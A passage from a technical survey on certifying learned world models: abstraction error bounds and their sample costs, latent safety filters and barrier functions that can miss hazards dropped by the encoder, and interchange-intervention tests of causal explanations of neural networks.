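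5. Report its answer together with the error bound.

Sixteen bits give 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker to handle. The encoder copies the labels into reserved bits, so a collision and a clear aisle never share a latent state, provided that somebody can tell the two apart when recording the run.

The 2021 version trained the encoder as a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Such networks can stop using the latent state. In one run on a pole-balancing task, the encoder ended up using only two latent states. Avoiding this took careful scheduling and a special way of replaying old data. That version also minimised quantities related to the losses rather than the losses themselves.

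*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the losses themselves into the training objective, which made distillation up to ten times faster. Its model also predicts each bit from the ones before it. The older model predicted each bit separately, which is wrong when the bits depend on each other. In the paper's four-state example, the best such model puts three-eighths of its probability on bit strings that represent no real state, and some of these are labelled both "goal" and "unsafe".

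The estimate of the transition loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next, averaged over all steps. It needs only one outcome per step, but it can overstate the loss because it counts randomness in the environment as error. When the warehouse's transitions are random, even an exact four-state model has an estimated loss of 0.56 in the aisle and 0.18 near a worker, although its true loss is zero. An operator who wants a bound near 0.001 would need an almost deterministic warehouse or a better estimator.

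### The price in samples

An average over samples differs from the true average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far. For *n* independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, the average is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, *n* is about 1.84 million. Also estimating the reward loss from the same samples replaces the 2 in the logarithm with a 4 and raises *n* to 2.19 million. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence only about doubles *n*, while a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

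The earlier rule of thumb needed only 3,000 passes without a collision to bound the collision probability by 0.001, because seeing no failures is strong evidence that the probability is small. Hoeffding's formula needs more samples because it has to work for any true probability, including one near a half, where samples vary the most.

The error bound then multiplies both the loss and the sampling tolerance by γ/(1 − γ). In their 2021 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 at 99.5 percent confidence, which takes about 33,400 steps. At γ = 0.99, that tolerance alone adds 0.99 to the error bound. Reducing its contribution to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 294 million samples for a single loss.

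Successive steps of one run are also not independent. A robot that waits beside the same worker for fifty steps collects little more information than it would in one. The proof by Delgrange and colleagues treats the steps as independent draws in the limit of a long run, so it does not account for the error in a finite run. An operator could take one step from each of 1.84 million separate runs, or use a formula that allows for how quickly the influence of past states fades. The bound also requires fixing *n* in advance. Someone who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks good needs a bound that stays valid under repeated checking.

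### What the experiments certify

The 2023 paper applies the method to five standard simulated tasks. The model checker computed the discounted probability of failing before the end of an episode, with γ = 0.99. For the pole and the spacecraft, failure means an unsafe position or angle. For the two swing-up or climbing tasks, it means missing the goal position, and for the pendulum, it means failing to reach a safe region and stay there. The last column applies the formula γ*L*/(1 − γ) to the reported losses.

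| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure probability in the model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Land a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 gives no information. At γ = 0.99, the loss would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative, and about 0.001 to bound the error at 0.1. Even the spacecraft model, which has the smallest loss, gives a bound below 1 only for events within seven steps. The 2021 paper describes losses of 0.2 to 0.6 as upper bounds on the distance between model and environment, but its formula multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), so the losses are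 upper bounds only when γ is at most one half.

Randomness explains little of these large losses. The pole, car, arm and pendulum simulators are deterministic between restarts, so a single outcome is enough to know the next step from a given state. The losses are large because each latent state covers a region of real states, and the next latent state depends on where in that region the system is. The model can only give a probability for each possible next latent state. Its overall answers may still be right, as with the averaged warehouse model when the averages hold, but the transition loss can't show that.

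There is some evidence that the models are much more accurate than their bounds guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues compared the total reward each distilled policy earned in the real environment with the total its model predicted. The gaps ranged from 0.04 for the spacecraft to 4.3 for the pendulum. If rewards lie between −½ and ½, as the theory assumes, totals can range from −50 to 50. The distilled policies also performed roughly as well as the originals. But these are test results, and a similar total reward doesn't establish a similar risk of a rare failure.

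For each task, the table shows the distilled policy with the best balance of performance and loss. A confidence level computed for one model doesn't automatically apply to a model chosen as the best of several, so a certifier should re-estimate the chosen model's loss on fresh runs.

### When the guarantee lapses

Even with a tiny loss, the guarantee covers only the distilled policy. The original network may act differently in two states that share the same bits, so the operator has to deploy the distilled policy to benefit from the proof. (An accurate model can still leave room for failures, which the next section takes up.)

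The loss is also an average over the states that this policy visits. Suppose the robot enters the shortcut on one step in a thousand, and the model is completely wrong there. The shortcut adds only 0.001 to the loss. If the operator retrains the robot and it spends half its steps in the shortcut, the loss rises to at least 0.5, although neither the warehouse nor the model has changed. A change in the warehouse, such as new forklift traffic, can have the same effect without any retraining. In either case, the old samples no longer represent what the robot encounters, so the certificate no longer applies.

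Delgrange calls current estimators of abstraction error conservative and often static, and proposes updating them as the agent learns. The agent would estimate the error separately for each part of the environment and pass the estimates to the verifier and the planner. The planner could look many steps ahead in the model where the error is small. If the error is large or unknown, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified, as it should for the shortcut, and could send the robot to collect more data under supervision.

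For changes of policy, Delgrange points to safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of all world models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model. The method works for small, finite problems with large amounts of recorded data. Recent theory extends it to neural networks but doesn't provide a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

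For unforeseen situations, such as a blocked corridor, Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a new world model as a short program in a model checker's input language. The checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would revise it after each failure. The checker would not compare the program with the real corridor, so the new world model would need its own error estimate.

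The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and local estimates need a lot of data. Estimating the loss in each of 512 latent states to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence that all the estimates hold, takes about 50,000 independent samples per state, or 25 million in total. The states that matter most for safety are often those the robot visits least, so they would be the last to get enough samples.

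### Extending trust by symmetry

Sampling provides little information about situations the robot has never met. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses symmetry to cover some of them. For example, if a robot pushes a block across an empty table, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees should rotate the block's path by 90 degrees too. A model with this symmetry built in is equally accurate in every orientation.

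Wang's main theorem assumes that the encoder, the model's predictions and the real environment all respect the symmetry, and that turning the scene turns the latent states without changing the distances between them. Under these assumptions, turning the starting state and the actions together leaves the prediction error unchanged, for every starting state, every turn and every number of steps. This is because the predicted and true futures both turn with the scene, so the distance between them stays the same. If the assumptions hold for a few basic transformations, they also hold for every combination of them.

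Wang tests this on a toy system with six switches, where each action flips some of them. Training used only the six single flips and the action that flips nothing, yet the symmetric model was accurate to machine precision on all 64 combinations. An ordinary network's error rose from about 0.00002 on its training actions to 0.59 when all six switches flipped. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the symmetric model's error was the same in every orientation. An ordinary network 160 times larger had two to three times as much error in orientations missing from its training data.

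The theorem guarantees that the error stays constant across transformations, but the error can still be large. In another of Wang's experiments, the symmetric model's relative error stayed at exactly 0.2625 through eight successive transformations. A certifier therefore also needs to estimate the error from samples in at least one orientation.

A second theorem covers approximate symmetry and describes how a small mismatch grows over time. As with the rounding errors in the previous section, the total error stays bounded if the system shrinks differences and keeps accumulating if the system preserves them. If the system amplifies differences, the error grows exponentially, and a more accurate model helps little. For example, if differences grow by a factor of *e*⁰·¹ per step, an initial mismatch of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 46 steps. Making the initial mismatch ten times smaller delays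 this by only about 23 steps.

To apply this, Wang estimates the growth rates from the learned model. In a 40-variable system that imitates the chaos of weather, a symmetric model recovered the rates well, while an ordinary network overestimated the largest by a factor of about 3.4. Wang then gave a forecaster a limited number of fresh observations and used the rates to decide when to take them. Forecasts exceeded the error limit on a median of 10 percent of steps with the symmetric model's rates, compared with 63 percent with the ordinary network's. Correcting the ordinary network's rates on extra data closed the gap, so the advantage of symmetry here was that it did not need those data. Exceeding the limit on 10 percent of steps would still be too often for a safety guarantee.

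The method also works poorly for systems that neither stretch nor shrink differences much. For the T-shaped block, the measured rates explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how long forecasts stayed accurate. Wang gives a stricter calculation that produces a guaranteed horizon for small errors and gives no result when its conditions fail. The guaranteed horizon is tight only for systems that stretch and shrink differences in a very regular way.

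Wang's procedure computes the trusted region from the model alone, so it can't detect a difference between the model and the world. A model of the warehouse might treat the north and south aisles as mirror images, and the procedure would then extend the trusted region from one to the other. If forklifts use only the north aisle, the real warehouse lacks that symmetry. Somebody has to inspect the warehouse before relying on the result.

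## Carrying a safety proof from a compressed state back to the real system

A learned model can predict the latent state perfectly while the robot heads into danger, because the danger may depend on something the encoder drops. A transition loss of zero therefore doesn't show that the robot is safe. To extend a safety proof from the latent state to the physical state, a certifier also has to show how much safety can vary among physical states that share a latent state. Recent work does this for proofs that use barrier functions.

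### Barriers and latent safety filters

A barrier function gives every state a number *h*, which is negative in unsafe states and zero or more in safe ones. For a robot near a worker, *h* could be the distance between them in metres, minus a required half metre. The robot stays safe if *h* never falls faster than a fixed rate α times its current value:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

With α = 0.5 per second, a robot with 2 metres to spare may lose at most 1 metre of that margin per second. With 0.2 metres to spare it may lose at most 0.1 metres per second, and with no margin left it must not lose any. A verifier can check this inequality at each state without computing whole runs.

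A control barrier function requires only that, in each state, some available action satisfies the inequality. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's planner proposes and replaces or corrects any that violates the inequality.

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from an open bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to put into an equation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed the latent safety filter for these cases. A classifier marks the latent states that show a failure. A program then uses a learned world model to estimate which latent states leave the robot unable to avoid a failure, and the filter takes over before the robot reaches one. The filter cut failures by 63.6 percent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. The paper notes that, even in theory,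 the assurance holds only in the robot's "representation of the world".

That filter switches abruptly between the planner and a backup policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) instead enforce a smooth barrier on the latent state to correct actions gradually. Robots completed twice as many tasks with this filter as with switching filters. The failure classifier also has to be smooth, because a steep classifier can produce a steep barrier.

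### A danger that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show with a system of two variables how such a filter can fail. Here *u* is the control input, and *a* and *b* are constants:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *u*

rate of change of *x*₂ = *bx*₁ − *ax*₂

The encoder keeps only the first variable, so the latent state is *z* = *x*₁. The latent model "*z* changes at rate *u*" is exact. The real system's safety depends on both variables, for example through *h* = 1 − *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, but a latent barrier can depend only on *z*. A natural choice is *B*(*z*) = 1 − *z*.

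Let *a* be −1, so that *x*₂ grows by itself, and let *x*₁ start at 0 with no control input. Then *z* stays at 0 and *B* stays at 1. If *x*₂ also starts at 0, true safety stays at 1 as well. But if *x*₂ starts at 0.1, it grows exponentially, and true safety falls to 0 after about 3 seconds and to −19 after 6, while *B* is still 1.

A monitor that receives only *z* and *u* can't distinguish these two runs, whatever its algorithm or memory, because *z* and *u* are the same in both at every moment. It must either raise an alarm in the safe run or miss the danger in the other. Checking the model's predictions doesn't help, since they are exactly right in both runs.

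A different barrier wouldn't solve the problem. A function of *z* can certify safety only if it doesn't exceed true safety in any state the system can reach. All states with *x*₁ = 0 share one latent state, and true safety has no lower limit among them, so no finite value of the function is low enough there.

The proof combines three conditions:

1. The dropped variable never affects the latent state.
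2. The dropped variable is unstable, so it grows unless something corrects it.
3. True safety falls without limit as the dropped variable grows.

If *x*₂ did affect *x*₁, by adding *cx*₂ to its rate of change, a monitor could work out *x*₂ from how *z* changes. This becomes unreliable when *c* is small. With *c* = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in *x*₂. If *x*₂ could reduce true safety by at most 0.5, the barrier 0.5 − *z* would be valid however large *x*₂ became.

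If *x*₂ shrinks instead of growing, its effect is limited but can still be dangerous. Mootz and colleagues hold *x*₁ at 0.5, set *b* to 1 and start *x*₂ between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier *B* is then always 0.5. True safety never falls below 0.1 when *a* = 0.8, but it approaches −0.5 when *a* = 0.25, because *x*₂ shrinks too slowly to offset the push from *x*₁.

For linear systems, the paper gives an exact test that applies when the visible part of the state stays bounded and a few technical conditions hold. A barrier can carry over with a finite margin if true safety doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows; otherwise, no continuous barrier can. The test requires only the system's equations, the encoder and the safety function, so an engineer can run it before training a policy.

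### How much safety the latent barrier guarantees

When the hidden variation is limited, Mootz and colleagues prove a lower bound on true safety. Suppose that *B* satisfies the barrier inequality in the learned model at rate α. Write η for the largest difference between how fast the latent state really changes and how fast the model predicts it will change. Write *G* for the gradient bound, the most that *B* can change per unit of movement in the latent state. In the real system,

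rate of change of *B* ≥ −α*B* − *G*η

If *B* falls to −*G*η/α, the right-hand side is zero and *B* can't fall any further. The model-error margin is therefore *G*η/α. A steep barrier has a large *G*, so it needs a larger margin for the same model error.

The second margin covers physical states that share a latent state. For each latent state, the certifier picks one of these as a reference and makes sure that *B* is no higher than true safety there. Write *D* for the most that true safety can drop between a reference and any other reachable state with the same latent state. Then, for any run that starts with *B* at −*G*η/α or above,

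*h* ≥ −(*G*η/α + *D*)

With a gradient bound of 1, a model error of 0.05, a rate of 0.5 and a variation of 0.2, the margins are 0.1 and 0.2, and the floor is −0.3. If *h* is the distance to spare in metres, the robot may come up to 30 centimetres too close to the worker. Even with a perfect model, it could still come up to 20 centimetres too close.

To rule out any violation, the designer tightens the barrier by enforcing *B* − 0.3 instead of *B*. Model error can still push the tightened barrier down to −0.1, but then *B* is 0.2 and true safety is at least zero. The run must also start with *B* at 0.2 or more.

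Tightening the barrier makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so the verifier has to check it again. At *B* = 0.3, the original barrier allows *B* to fall by 0.15 per second, while the tightened one doesn't allow it to fall at all. A robot whose brakes are just strong enough for the original barrier may have no action that satisfies the tightened one.

The model-error margin comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They handle hidden variation by certifying only latent states to which no unsafe physical state maps. In the two-variable counterexample, every latent state has an unsafe physical state mapped to it, so their theorem doesn't apply to any of them.

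The method works well if the encoder keeps everything that safety depends on. In one example, two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart, and the encoder keeps their relative position. The model error is at most 1, the gradient bound is 1 and the rate is 2, so the margin is 0.5 and the filter enforces a distance of 5. The cars stayed far enough apart in a simulation where the disturbance always pushed them together.

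### The cartpole experiment

Mootz and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 metres to each side. True safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. They first used an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed. Two runs with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds therefore had identical latent histories. Yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

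The paper then trains 60 encoders that compress the four physical variables into two numbers. All of them learn to predict the latent state and imitate an expert controller, and half must also make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. For each encoder, the paper compares the highest value of the barrier with the sum of the two margins. If the sum is larger, the bound does not guarantee safety in any state.

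| | Without position training | With position training |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when reading the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median variation in safety | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders with the useful bounds had the larger average model error, so a certifier who looked only at that error would have preferred the wrong group. A variation of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of track. The first group has 29 encoders because the cart left the track in the run with the thirtieth. In that run, the barrier value was still 0.26 when the true safety value reached zero.

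The carts stayed on the track with the other 59 encoders, so the experiment compares the encoders' safety guarantees rather than their accident rates. Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from samples, which doesn't certify them. They also gave the encoders the true physical state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have, and they didn't build a filter that enforces the tightened barrier.

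### Why trained encoders drop dangerous variables

Ordinary training can produce the hidden-variable problem. One common method trains the encoder and the model to predict the next latent state, with an extra term that keeps latent states spread out. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that, for some linear systems, this training can reach the best possible score while the encoder discards every unstable direction. The stable directions can be predictable on their own, and the score does not reward keeping the unstable ones. A controller that receives only the latent state then cannot stabilise the system.

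*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) shows that this flaw remains however far ahead the model predicts. In the paper's simulation, a flexible arm controlled with such a model hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. Training the model to reconstruct the full physical state over many steps kept the arm upright. The paper proves that this training works for linear systems if the latent state is large enough, though the result concerns stability rather than barriers.

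Toso and colleagues instead train the encoder so that the robot's actions can be inferred from the latent states before and after them. This preserves information about what the robot can affect, but it may omit a hazard that the robot can't affect. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used this training method for a ball that moves through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the encoder left it out of the latent states.

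They also measured the problem without access to the true state. They sorted logged moves into cells with similar latent states and actions, and calculated the share of safe moves that were in a cell with a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all of these safe moves to reject every logged hazard. The share was 96 to 97 percent for the original encoder and 44 to 46 percent for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. These figures depend on cell size, so they are useful for comparing encoders but don't measure risk.

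### Failures on real robots

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem on a robot arm. In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

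In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with a touch sensor did so once.

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict infrared images from colour images. With this model, the arm needed only the colour camera, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It acted earlier than the arm with the infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't measure the temperature.

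For the rice, they recalibrated the filters using 50 recorded spills. Both filters then allowed a spill in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter blocked 82 percent of harmless pours, while the filter with the touch sensor blocked 40 percent. Recalibration can make a filter more cautious without giving it any information about whether the bottle is full.

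### Moving a barrier from a simple model to a quadrotor

A designer who knows the equations of both systems can carry a barrier over without learning an encoder. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) transfers a barrier from a point that can accelerate in any direction to a four-rotor drone. The method uses a simulation function, which measures the mismatch between the two systems' states. A rule for controlling the point must make this mismatch shrink over time.

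For each quadrotor state, the method finds the point state with the smallest mismatch. The transferred control barrier function is the point's barrier at that state, minus a margin that grows with the remaining mismatch. In a simulation, the quadrotor's planned route passed through obstacles, and a filter using the transferred barrier steered the quadrotor around them.

The simulation doesn't test the margin, however, because the matching point copies the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the mismatch and the margin are both zero. A point can also accelerate sideways immediately, while a quadrotor has to tilt first. The proof assumes the point's barrier inequality holds for every action, but a control barrier function guarantees only that some action satisfies it. A certifier would need to show separately that the quadrotor always has such an action. Bousias and colleagues add that simulation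 functions are hard to construct for complex systems.

### What a reviewer should ask for

1. A definition of true safety in physical variables, with evidence that the sensors can detect each one. No encoder can recover what the sensors don't record.
2. A test on pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard. In the maze study, 600 pairs had the same ball and action but a different block position, so that the action was safe in only one scene. The original encoder put both scenes of every pair in the same cell, while the separate safety encoder did so for only 9 percent.
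3. For each dropped variable that affects safety, evidence that it shrinks without correction, and how fast, or a limit on the harm it can do.
4. Separate worst-case bounds for the model error and the variation in safety, over a stated region. An average such as the transition loss can't replace either, and the largest value in a sample may be below the true maximum.
5. A proof that the barrier is no higher than true safety at the reference states, and that the tightened barrier satisfies its inequality within the limits of the robot's motors and brakes.
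6. A test of the backup action. A filter that intervenes in time is useless if its backup policy leaves the pan on the hotplate.
7. The share of hazards missed, for each type of hazard, and the share of safe actions refused. In the maze, the filter on the original encoder accepted about 2 percent of all hazards, as intended, but 15 percent of those that the block caused. These rates came from random actions, so the reviewer should also ask for rates on the actions that the real planner proposes.

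## Testing an explanation of a neural network by intervening on it

When the low-level system is a neural network, a certifier can stop it halfway through a computation, change one number, and let it carry on. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, which they can't do for the weather or an economy. They can therefore check an explanation of a network against what happens inside it, as well as against its outputs.

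### When one causal model describes another

A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An explanation of the network, such as a ten-line algorithm, is a causal model with far fewer variables.

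Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined what it means for a smaller causal model to describe a larger one correctly. Their definition uses a state map φ and a second map, ω, which pairs each permitted intervention *i* on the low-level system with an intervention on the description. For every permitted *i*:

φ(result of *i* in the system) = result of ω(*i*) in the description

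Testing an explanation by intervention extends the rule φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*)) from steps in time to interventions. Changing part of the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as translating the change into the explanation's terms and making it there.

The paper's example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Their experiments contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Any model that includes only the total must be wrong about one of the diets.

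Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition accepts too much, for two reasons. First, for models with chance, it compares only probabilities, which can hide a real difference. Suppose a lamp is on when either its switch is up or a fair coin landed heads, but not both. The lamp is on half the time whether the switch is up or down, so a model in which the switch does nothing gives the right probabilities, even though, for a given coin result, flipping the switch always changes whether the lamp is on. Second, the certifier chooses ω separately from φ, and can pair up interventions in a way that hides differences.

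Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, removes both loopholes. The certifier sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and may leave some low-level variables out. Each high-level variable's value depends only on its own group, and the groups determine which interventions match. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing a single voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the high-level model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters.

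### The three-number adder

Suppose a network adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and never makes a mistake. It might add *x* and *y* first, or *y* and *z* first, or all three at once. These algorithms give the same sum for all 1,000 possible inputs, so no test on ordinary inputs can tell them apart.

Being able to read a value from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network whose middle layer computes *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*. The output copies the second number and ignores the others. A researcher can read *x* + *y* perfectly from the middle layer, but the network never uses it.

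An interchange intervention can distinguish a network that uses *x* + *y* from one that ignores it. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces part of its internal state with the values that part has on a source input. Take the hypothesis that the network computes *x* + *y* at some location and then adds *z*. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the hypothesis predicts an output of 12, which is the source's sum of 9 plus the base's 3. The researcher then makes the swap at that location in the network. If the location plays the supposed role, the output is 12. If the network ignores *x* + *y*, the output stays at 6.

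Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct. The network that ignores *x* + *y* would score 6.7 percent over all pairs of inputs, because the prediction is correct by chance whenever base and source have the same sum. On a task with only two possible answers, chance can account for half the score or more, so an accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant location would score.

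The choice of inputs matters too. For the pair above, the output would also be 12 if the location held *y* + *z* (1 + 11) or *x* + *z* (2 + 10). An output of 12 therefore shows that the location holds the sum of two of the digits, but not which two. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, so the output would be 14 for *x* + *y*, 12 for *y* + *z* and 13 for *x* + *z*.

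Three digits allow a million pairs of base and source inputs, few enough to test them all. Geiger and colleagues prove that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if every prediction is correct, both for this location and for the one that stores *z*. The proof covers only swaps between real inputs. Lorenz and Tull call this weaker relation interchange abstraction and define it separately because it does not cover internal states that no input produces. For example, no pair of digits adds up to 4.5, so the test does not show what the network would do if somebody set the location that stores the sum to 4.5.

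### The procedure

For larger networks, researchers can run only a sample of the possible swaps. They usually proceed as follows:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, with a named variable for each intermediate result.
2. For each variable, choose a location in the network, or train a program to find one.
3. Choose the inputs and the swaps to make.
4. Make each swap in the algorithm and in the network, and compute the share of matching outputs.
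5. Look for a pattern in the failures, and revise the algorithm or the range of inputs it is meant to cover.

The third step often starts by removing inputs on which the network gives the wrong answer, because the algorithm isn't meant to explain those errors. The certificate's domain must then exclude those inputs too.

### Finding the location

A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² subsets, and there may be none that stores only the hypothesized quantity, because networks often spread a quantity across neurons that also carry other things. For example, an adder with inputs (*x*, *y*, *z*) might compute *s* = *x* + *y* but store *s* and *z* in two mixed neurons, *a* = *s* + 2*z* and *b* = 2*s* − *z*. Its output is (3*a* + *b*)/5, which equals *s* + *z*. For the base input (1, 3, 5), *a* = 14 and *b* = 3, and for the source input (4, 5, 6), *a* = 21 and *b* = 12. If one neuron stored *s*, replacing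 its base value with its source value would give the source's *s* plus the base's *z*, which is 9 + 5 = 14. Swapping only *a* gives 13.2 and swapping only *b* gives 10.8, so neither neuron passes the test.

But *s* does have its own direction. Raising *s* by 1 adds 1 to *a* and 2 to *b*, and leaves *z* alone. Replacing only the component in that direction changes the base's neurons to 19 and 13, and the output is (57 + 13)/5 = 14. In general, if the columns of a matrix *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap replaces the base's activations *h* with

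*h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

where *h*′ are the source's activations. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns *R* by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts *R* until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

The method found perfect alignments on two simple tasks. In one task, the high-level variable recorded whether one word's meaning implies another's. The activations aligned with that variable also encoded the two words separately, so the variable was right but left out some of the network's structure.

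The original method requires the user to choose the number of directions. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too.

Training adjusts *R* to make swaps succeed, so only swaps between new inputs count as evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the later version to look for the carry digit in two versions of a language model that add four-digit numbers. On new problems, the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other. The directions the search found are therefore not a reliable carry variable, though the models may still store a carry digit that the search missed.

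Both methods require somebody to propose the algorithm. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) gets candidates from the network itself by pruning, which means removing neurons that matter little. The method scores each neuron by how much its activation varies, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. It replaces the lowest-scoring neurons with their average values, which it can fold into the next layer's constants. The resulting smaller network is the candidate description, and interchange interventions on the remaining neurons test it.

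In a network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, Asiaee pruned a layer of 512 neurons. The test swapped each remaining neuron with probability one half:

| Neurons kept | Accuracy on ordinary images | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | about 98% | 95% |
| 256 | about 98% | 78% |

Removing another 128 neurons hardly changed the answers on ordinary images, but the smaller network no longer responded to internal changes as the original did.

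The choice of neurons can also depend on irrelevant details. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves this network's function unchanged. After random rescalings, an older method that ranks neurons only by how much they vary kept a different set, and its interchange accuracy fell from 78 to 59 percent. Asiaee's score accounts for the outgoing weights, so the selected neurons stayed the same.

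A pruned network of 256 unnamed neurons is small enough to help a verifier, but it isn't an explanation a person can read. The test also doesn't swap any neuron that pruning removed, so it can't support predictions about changes to those neurons.

### Reading the failures

An accuracy of 78 percent could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right on most inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A program then searches for a large set of inputs, called a bucket, in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked. They also train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, which tests whether the pattern extends beyond the inputs they sorted.

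They first tried this on the language model GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". One location seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78 percent. The sorting revealed a bucket in which "A and B" was always false. The answer in that bucket is always C, which suggests that the location holds C and not the final answer. The 78 percent fits this reading, because if A, B and C are each true half the time, a location that holds only C would score about 81 percent when tested as the location of the final answer.

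Repeating the procedure on "A and B" recovered the rest of the algorithm. The model computes "A and B" and then combines it with C, rather than computing "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input.

In a harder task, Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to name the person who filled a given container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs had a link. The hypothesis held for questions about the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. Interchange accuracy was 90 percent on inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 percent on inputs selected by one that used the model's internal features. An explanation limited to those inputs could be worth certifying if the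 certificate includes the classifier and the share of inputs it accepts.

A high score inside a bucket can also be uninformative. Li, Tan and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for directions that encode the language spoken in a city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3 percent of the time overall, but about 98 percent of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so directions with no effect on the model's output would also score almost 100 percent in these buckets. Before accepting a bucket, a certifier should check that its swaps are supposed to change the answer.

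Engineers who control a network's training can also change the network to fit the algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab post describes interchange intervention training, which makes swaps during training and corrects the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. The trained network still needs to be tested on new swaps.

### How a language model adds months

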